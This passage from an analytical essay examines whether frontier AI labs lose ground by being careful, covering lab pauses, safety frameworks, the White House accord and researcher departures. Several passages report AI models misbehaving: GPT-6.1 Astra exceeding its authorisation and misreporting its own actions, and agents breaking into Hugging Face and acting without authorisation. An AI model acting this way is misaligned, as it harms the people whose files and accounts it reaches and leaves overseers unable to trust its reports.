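The two companies have since discussed slowing down together. Siddiqui reported that Altman told staff in September about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Altman also backed Amodei's call for slower development, which, according to TechSpot, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A lab that slows down alone avoids that legal risk but has no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

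### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to release it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help.

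OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Customers who let an agent use their files and accounts care about both. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. OpenAI may have lost less by shelving the model than it would have by selling it.

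OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and the newer Sol and Luna models. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October. On 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), so shelving GPT-6.1 did not push OpenAI out of the top two. GPT-6.1 might have put OpenAI in first place for a few weeks, but nobody outside the company can check.

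Further delays are likely, because OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. He also writes that no incident prompted the decision, which makes the delay a better example of voluntary restraint than the pauses that summer.

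Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post questioned this, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay might barely set it back. Another replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were misrepresenting the delay. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would set it back more than the six-week delay alone.

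Outsiders can't settle this without seeing Anthropic's training schedule, and it is too early to know what rivals will do with the six weeks. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards that would also bind Anthropic's competitors if they agreed to them.

### Converting a delay into lost capability

To compare these delays, it helps to know how much AI improves in a few weeks. The non-profit METR measures this with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, and its own working time may be different.

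In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) estimated in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That increase implies a doubling time of slightly over four months, though METR switched to new, harder tasks in between.

If a lab loses t months of progress, it falls behind by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the factor is 2^(1.4/3.6), or about 1.3. The last column of the table shows the horizon of a lab that is this far behind a rival whose horizon is 27 hours.

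| Delay or lag | Length | Factor | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause | At most 11 days | 1.07 | 25 hours |
| OpenAI's first pause | 2 weeks | 1.09 | 25 hours |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 1.3 | 21 hours |
| Best open-weight model behind best closed models | 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |

The lag of about three months comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared the benchmark scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with those of the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which converts to a factor of 3.2. The conversion is approximate because Raschka did not use METR's tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

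By this measure, neither of OpenAI's pauses set it back much. A six-week delay is more serious, because it equals half the lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight one. A delay also puts a lab further behind than it used to, because progress has sped up. In 2025, METR reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a six-week delay would have put a lab behind by a factor of only 1.15.

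The table probably overstates what the labs lost, because it treats each delay as if all progress had stopped. METR's trend reflects larger training runs, better algorithms, better data and improvements after pretraining, and a pause usually stops only some of this work. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs in August. Anthropic can keep improving models it has already pretrained, and Bengio and colleagues find that techniques applied after pretraining are an increasingly important source of progress. If half of a lab's progress continues during a six-week delay, the lab loses three weeks of progress, and the factor falls from 1.3 to 1.14. A lab may also catch up afterwards, for example by using newly added computing power to run experiments it designed during the pause.

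The loss could also be larger than the table shows. A lab that uses its newest model for research has to wait longer for that help if the model is delayed. Anthropic's transfer of product engineers in the summer also slowed work unrelated to training.

How much a pause hurts a lab's competitive position depends on how long its rivals pause. If two labs each stop for three weeks, neither gains on the other, but both lose ground to a third that keeps going.

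Labs have so far tested only short delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. A lab that stopped all progress for one year while its rivals continued would fall behind by a factor of ten. The experience of 2026 provides little evidence about whether a company could survive that.

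### Anthropic's commercial position in late 2026

Anthropic is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that careful labs fall behind. In September, Amodei said the company aimed to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. By several measures, it was succeeding. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking in November with a score of 65.

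Anthropic's revenue has grown fast. In August, Kahn (2026) wrote in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that the company was on course for $65 billion a year. Fortune reported in November that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 to 47 percent, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

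Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week. By 4 December, four days after Amodei disclosed the training delay, they were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Fortune. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, but the price is too volatile for a few days of trading to show whether they welcomed it, ignored it or reacted to something else.

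### The Pentagon dispute and what customers reward

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns a different kind of precaution, a limit on what customers may do with a model. Such a limit doesn't have to delay training or release, but it can lose a lab sales, as happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI took its place on classified networks.

The direct loss was small. The contract the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The supply-chain-risk label was a greater threat because it could also discourage military contractors and other businesses from buying Anthropic's models.

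However, customers did not leave in large numbers. The growth rates Fortune reported imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, and $11.6 billion in the second. Some contractors may well have left, but revenue from other customers far more than made up for any lost business. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

Downloads of Anthropic's app jumped after the refusal. This is the best evidence that customers reward such a stand, and Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* interprets it that way. But downloading the app was free, and many people may have done it to express a view about surveillance, weapons or the government. People who support a company in a public dispute with the Pentagon won't necessarily wait six weeks for a safer model.

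OpenAI's experience suggests that a strong model matters more to many customers than a clean safety record. In September, less than two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had more demand for GPT-6 Astra than it could serve. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Some businesses may have quietly chosen another supplier, but neither company has published figures on customers who switched because of safety.

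### Why one successful lab can't settle the question

Anthropic's success disproves the strongest version of the argument, that a lab more careful than its rivals must fall out of the race. But it doesn't show that caution helped. Anthropic's focus on selling to businesses, its strength in coding, or the enormous sums it has raised could also explain its growth.

Success could also lead to caution, rather than result from it. A company with the best model and a large income can afford to wait six weeks, while a struggling rival may not be able to. A leader may even gain from a general slowdown, because it makes catching up harder. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower development. Karpf argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern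 is genuine.

It is also unclear how careful Anthropic has been. The Next Web reports that in the first half of 2026 the company weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions. If it kept its lead partly by giving up precautions, its success would support the race models. In the Armstrong model, for example, the leader wins only by taking less care than it would like.

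There is also a selection problem. People notice Anthropic because it reached the frontier. A founder who insisted on much stricter precautions might never have raised enough money to train a frontier model, and nobody would count that company among the careful labs that failed.

Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and delays six weeks for safety. It loses half its lead but stays in first place, so the loss is easy to miss. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up parts of its commercial lead is consistent with this, but the company hasn't published enough for outsiders to estimate how much it gave up.

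The pretraining delay could provide better evidence, because it came from a single decision and its length is known. How much the delay hurts the lab will depend mainly on whether later models are also late and whether customers who leave during the wait come back. The first results won't be visible before 2027.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

Labs can also withhold a model from the public indefinitely while using it themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate about this at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

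A lab that keeps a model for internal use gives up the income from selling it, but this need not slow the lab's research. An unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Keeping a model internal may even protect a lab's lead. Rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers, a practice known as distillation, but they can't do this with a model they can't access. An internal-only policy might therefore be one of the precautions that slow a lab's research least.

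The commercial cost would grow with time. If competitors kept releasing better models and progress continued at METR's estimated rate, after about seven months their public models would have four times the time horizon of the last model the careful lab sold. Customers would then have a strong reason to leave, and the lab would need another way to pay for its computing power. Some of the people Mills spoke to see a compromise in which companies keep the frontier model in-house and sell business or scientific products that use it.

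A lab may also restrict its own employees' access to a model, which slows research. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused staff access to a model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

An internal-only policy does little about the risks that arise before release. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Rivals also can't see what a lab is doing with an unreleased model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, firms slow down together only if each can discover soon enough that the other has sped up. A lab that stops releasing its best models makes it harder for rivals to tell whether it has sped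 up, so they may keep racing even if the lab has become more careful.

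## What company policies say about less careful rivals

By April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax its precautions if other labs took less care. They did this in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which model capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its general promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

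### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023. The last version before the revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), lists capabilities that require stronger safeguards, including the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a biological or other weapon of mass destruction. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model lacked this ability, it had to add safeguards called ASL-3, which protect against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. The company expected the security safeguards alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

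If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it promised to withdraw the model from customers, or to delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to withdraw or delete a model.

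This promise already had an exception for careless rivals, which the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* lists among the additions of October 2024. If another developer passed one of the thresholds without similar safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

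### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some cases, but these now depend on its rivals.

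| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained catastrophic risk | Delay until Anthropic's own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
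| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help make biological weapons but didn't meet this standard would no longer trigger a promised pause, although Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such models.

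The table lists no promise for a race in which a careless rival is close behind, which is when the Armstrong model predicts the strongest pressure to cut safety. The promise for a clear lead resembles that model, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. That promise may never apply, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors rewards their care, but Anthropic needs strong evidence of what they do internally, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

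Anthropic has updated the policy four times since. The April update made explicit that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a clarification. Under the July update, a model does not count as highly capable if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is constant or slowing for other reasons. This change makes either promise to delay less likely to apply. The July version was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

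In November, the company voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So the company can be more careful than its written promises require, but rivals and customers can't count on this because it can reverse a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

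### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In announcing the revision, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- It is often unclear whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove that they were dangerous, and more thorough laboratory studies took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than about safety.
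- One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Only the last two concern acting alone. Other statements from the company put more weight on competition. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

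Anthropic's policy contains the most direct statement of the competitive-disadvantage argument by any lab. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research, and the world might end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its rules in anticipation of a loss. It had already met the ASL-3 requirements at what it calls reasonable cost.

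The race models give mixed support to the claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. In the Armstrong model, a lone pause does make the world less safe if the remaining rivals are close to each other. In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe falls even if only one lab slows down, though by less than a third as much as it would under a common rule.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely agree, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Critics also ask why another lab should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The old policy let Anthropic change its rules with its board's approval, so the company followed its own procedure. But a promise to pause matters mostly when pausing would hurt the lab competitively, and rivals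 have little reason to rely on a promise that the lab withdraws before then. In the models, a commitment to caution slows rivals down only if they believe it.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

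There is also a safety argument for the revision. A company that must stop when a model passes a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't passed it. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. A company that no longer has to pause may be franker in these reports, but it also has less reason to act on them.

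### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

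The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least careful developer. If a rival released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with safeguards slightly better than the rival's. Only the other conditions could then prevent a large cut in safeguards.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This vaguer condition gave Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI, because it could apply even if no rival had released a dangerous model, and it didn't commit the company to staying safer than its competitors.

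The rationale for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little once a less careful company offers the same dangerous capability. This is plausible for misuse. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from an unprotected model, a filter on a second model stops few attackers. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because each unsafe system adds its own danger. Suppose two labs each have a model with an independent 10 percent chance of escaping and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. If one lab makes its model safe, the chance falls to 10 percent, even if the other lab changes nothing.

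Frameworks have also spread good practices. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. This is some of the best evidence that rivals copy a careful lab. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and the firmest promise to pause didn't last.

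### The case for staying at the frontier

The clauses rest on a broader argument that a careful lab should stay at or near the frontier. On this view, powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so a careful lab that drops out only leaves the work to others. If it stays, it can study the most capable models, show competitors that precautions are practical, and give governments credible evidence about the risks. Amodei adds that democratic countries must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

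The case for a careful lab competing with less careful rivals depends largely on whether they would have advanced as fast without it. If rivals hurry because of its models, the lab creates part of the danger it wants to manage. It also has to remain more careful than the companies it is trying to beat, although the argument gives it a reason to cut any precaution that threatens its position. It is unclear how far ahead a lab needs to be. Amodei writes that a lab can influence others without leading, though less powerfully, which supports staying close to the frontier more than pushing it forward.

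### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about September 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team there. In an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh accepts that the company's founders were sincere and that its leaders care about the world. But Zarkesh argues that if they believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

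Zarkesh describes a gradual shift at Anthropic. The company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. The letter cites the end of the unilateral promise to pause as one concession to competition. Another is that Anthropic kept an option that lets business customers have their data deleted instead of stored. It had decided to drop the option, presumably because stored data helps it detect misuse.

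According to the letter, Anthropic sped up the race in three ways. It advanced the frontier itself, Chinese companies learned from its models through distillation, and OpenAI and Google came under more pressure to concentrate on self-improving AI. The letter also argues that Anthropic has a motive to think badly of its competitors, because its advances are easier to justify as defensive if OpenAI is reckless than if OpenAI shares its concerns. Zarkesh believes that this distrust and a hawkish attitude to China have made cooperation harder.

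The letter is an insider's testimony, and it can't show how fast AI would have progressed without Anthropic. Some evidence supports it. In Gan's model, for instance, labs race harder when a third competitor joins, though how much harder depends heavily on the assumptions. But Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI started the chatbot race without it. Developers could also distill any other leading public model. The letter's claim about motives is perhaps the most convincing, because it could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, but it applies to every lab that thinks itself the most responsible.

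Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the November delay and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. These are hard to reconcile with the idea that the company will do almost anything to stay ahead, though it made them only after taking the lead.

Faisal, citing Business Insider, writes that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, so we have to infer its position from Amodei's essay of 30 November. Amodei concedes that a leading lab accelerates the field and that the company has made many mistakes, but he maintains that its record justifies the strategy. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic accelerated the field, which leaves Zarkesh's main charge open.

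### OpenAI's calls for a slowdown

If every lab had to slow down, none would fall behind its rivals. In an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes executives and researchers who feel unable to slow down safely on their own and ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki, who had already signed the July employee statement on tools for a slowdown, wanted labs to take voluntary steps as well as follow binding rules.

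This went further than OpenAI's position in June, when the company argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay appeared and advertised it as a major advance. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

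The US government was unwilling to slow the labs down. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The labs make the same argument about careless rival companies. A rule that binds every American company removes the disadvantage of being careful among them, but Chinese companies might still take fewer precautions.

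### How Altman and Amodei would pace the race

Amodei's first essay on pacing, from the same autumn, proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the evaluators have since begun work. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier development and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

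Altman was more open to an agreement between companies, such as the coordinated pause he raised with OpenAI's staff in September. Such a pause could take effect sooner than a law, but it would depend on trust and might violate antitrust rules. A law could bind companies that don't want to slow down, but Congress would have to pass it.

The companies have also emphasised different ways to check on each other. According to Faisal, OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses on 22 November and proposed a framework for safety metrics that the industry could share. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Labs could, for example, agree on how fast this number may fall. Evaluators inside a company can examine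 much more than one number, but their conclusions involve more judgement.

Zarkesh calls OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch", because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would reciprocate. But Zarkesh suspects that OpenAI may expect a rule based on loss to favour its own position, and points out that loss is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning or safety filters, for example, so a lab could obey a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models much more capable through later training.

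Any such rule will suit some labs better than others, because an equal delay preserves the leader's position while a fixed limit on capability lets followers catch up. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to every mechanism that would take away its lead, and wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Outsiders will then be able to compare its proposals with OpenAI's in more detail.

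### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Bessent ruled out a pause, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mainly sells the chips the others use. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the executives who met President Trump, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company.

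Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. According to Amodei, the accord also recommends that the whole industry adopt something similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. This could reduce the disadvantage of careful testing, because a lab that pays for audits loses less if its competitors pay for them too. If the labs share the results, audits might also give them some evidence about one another's precautions, which Anthropic needs to keep its promise to match careful competitors.

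Mascellino (2026) emphasises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties, so a company that skimps on its audits risks only its reputation. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so a lab that slows down still falls behind the other signatories. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. In Gan's model, more safety research only partly makes up for the lack of a speed limit. Forcing every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent.

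Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Legal force could add penalties and make it harder for a company to save money by skipping audits. But the labs would still be racing, under stricter supervision, unless the government also limited how fast they could develop AI.

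## Researchers who left over caution, in both directions

Noam Shazeer is the best-known researcher to leave a frontier lab that was too careful for him. He quit Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. More people have publicly quit because they thought their lab wasn't careful enough, including some who worked at Anthropic. But researchers with that complaint have more reason to make it public.

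### Noam Shazeer and Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and, with seven others, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. He later worked with Daniel De Freitas on Meena, a chatbot that Google presented in 2020 but never released. According to 虎嗅网's *刚刚，OpenAI把Transformer作者挖走了* (2026), Meena scored better than similar chatbots, but Google was worried about the risks. In 2021 the two men left and founded Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters.

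Google's worries were only partly about safety, since it also had a reputation and a search business to protect. Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies see too much brand risk to launch anything fun. A startup with the same safety standards could have released Meena sooner, because it had much less to lose from an embarrassing answer. Holding back a product can therefore drive out a leading researcher, but this case doesn't show that safety rules alone would have done so.

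In 2023, Character.AI raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and people downloaded its app more than 1.7 million times in the first week. But running the models was expensive, and the company came under pressure over harmful content. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back as a co-leader of its Gemini models. The money also paid for the licence and went partly to Character.AI's investors, so the full $2.7 billion was not the price of Google's caution.

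Character.AI declined after its founders left. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and on 12 October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of the company's 2023 valuation, though a court still had to approve the sale.

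The lawsuits concern the kind of harm that a careful company tries to avoid, so they make Google's hesitation look more reasonable, but they don't prove that Google was right to hold back Meena. Character.AI sold companionship to a young audience, and Google might have released a more restrained product. OpenAI, which released a general chatbot the year after Shazeer left Google, became one of the world's most valuable startups.

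### Shazeer's move to OpenAI

On 18 June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google again, this time to lead research on model architecture at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he called the decision difficult and praised his colleagues at Google. He did not complain about caution in the announcement.

虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) suggests two reasons for Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI. After he returned to Google, several departments had to review each new chatbot product, which took months. Google also deleted some of his controversial posts on its internal forums and limited what he could post. This is the outlet's interpretation, and Shazeer may have had other motives. Altman said he had wanted to work with him for ten years, and OpenAI was preparing to go public.

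In the same week, John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. He is unlikely to have joined Anthropic because he disliked precautions. If the two departures had a common cause, it was more likely Google's size or rivals' offers.

If Shazeer did move to get away from delays, the timing was bad, because by 1 October OpenAI had paused some of its training twice and shelved a finished model. A researcher who changes labs to avoid precautions can't be sure that the new lab will keep taking fewer of them.

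### Limits on what researchers may publish

The clearest complaints about limits on publication concern trade secrets. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced reviews that made it harder to publish research, and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. According to the report, the reviews had contributed to some departures, and one former researcher said that being unable to publish was a career killer.

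This supports the idea that restrictions push researchers out, but Google DeepMind restricted publication to stay ahead of competitors, not out of caution. A lab with no interest in safety would have the same reason to do so. A researcher who wants to publish freely therefore gains little by moving to a risk-accepting lab, unless that lab also shares its methods.

Some limits on publication have driven out people who wanted to write about risks. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. She then founded an independent research institute. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He accepted that a company needs some publication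 limits, but wrote that OpenAI now reviewed its output from so many angles that he couldn't publish on everything he thought important. He has since founded a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies.

It is hard to find a researcher who publicly quit over a publication limit meant to prevent misuse. One explanation is that labs rarely need to cite safety to justify such limits. A method that would help an attacker train a dangerous model would usually help a competitor too, so the lab would keep it secret anyway.

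### Leaving OpenAI for a more careful lab, 2020 to 2024

Anthropic exists because a group of researchers left OpenAI. The table lists that group and three of the people who left in 2024.

| Who left OpenAI | When | Stated reason | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and several colleagues | 2020–21 | Larger models needed to come with more work on safety | Founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | No longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project, an outside research group |
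| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety had taken second place to "shiny products" | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, later Thinking Machines |

Leike's case nearly reverses the competitive-disadvantage argument. He co-led a team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike said the team had often struggled to get enough. If so, OpenAI saved computing power on safety research but lost one of the team's leaders, who joined a competitor within two weeks of resigning.

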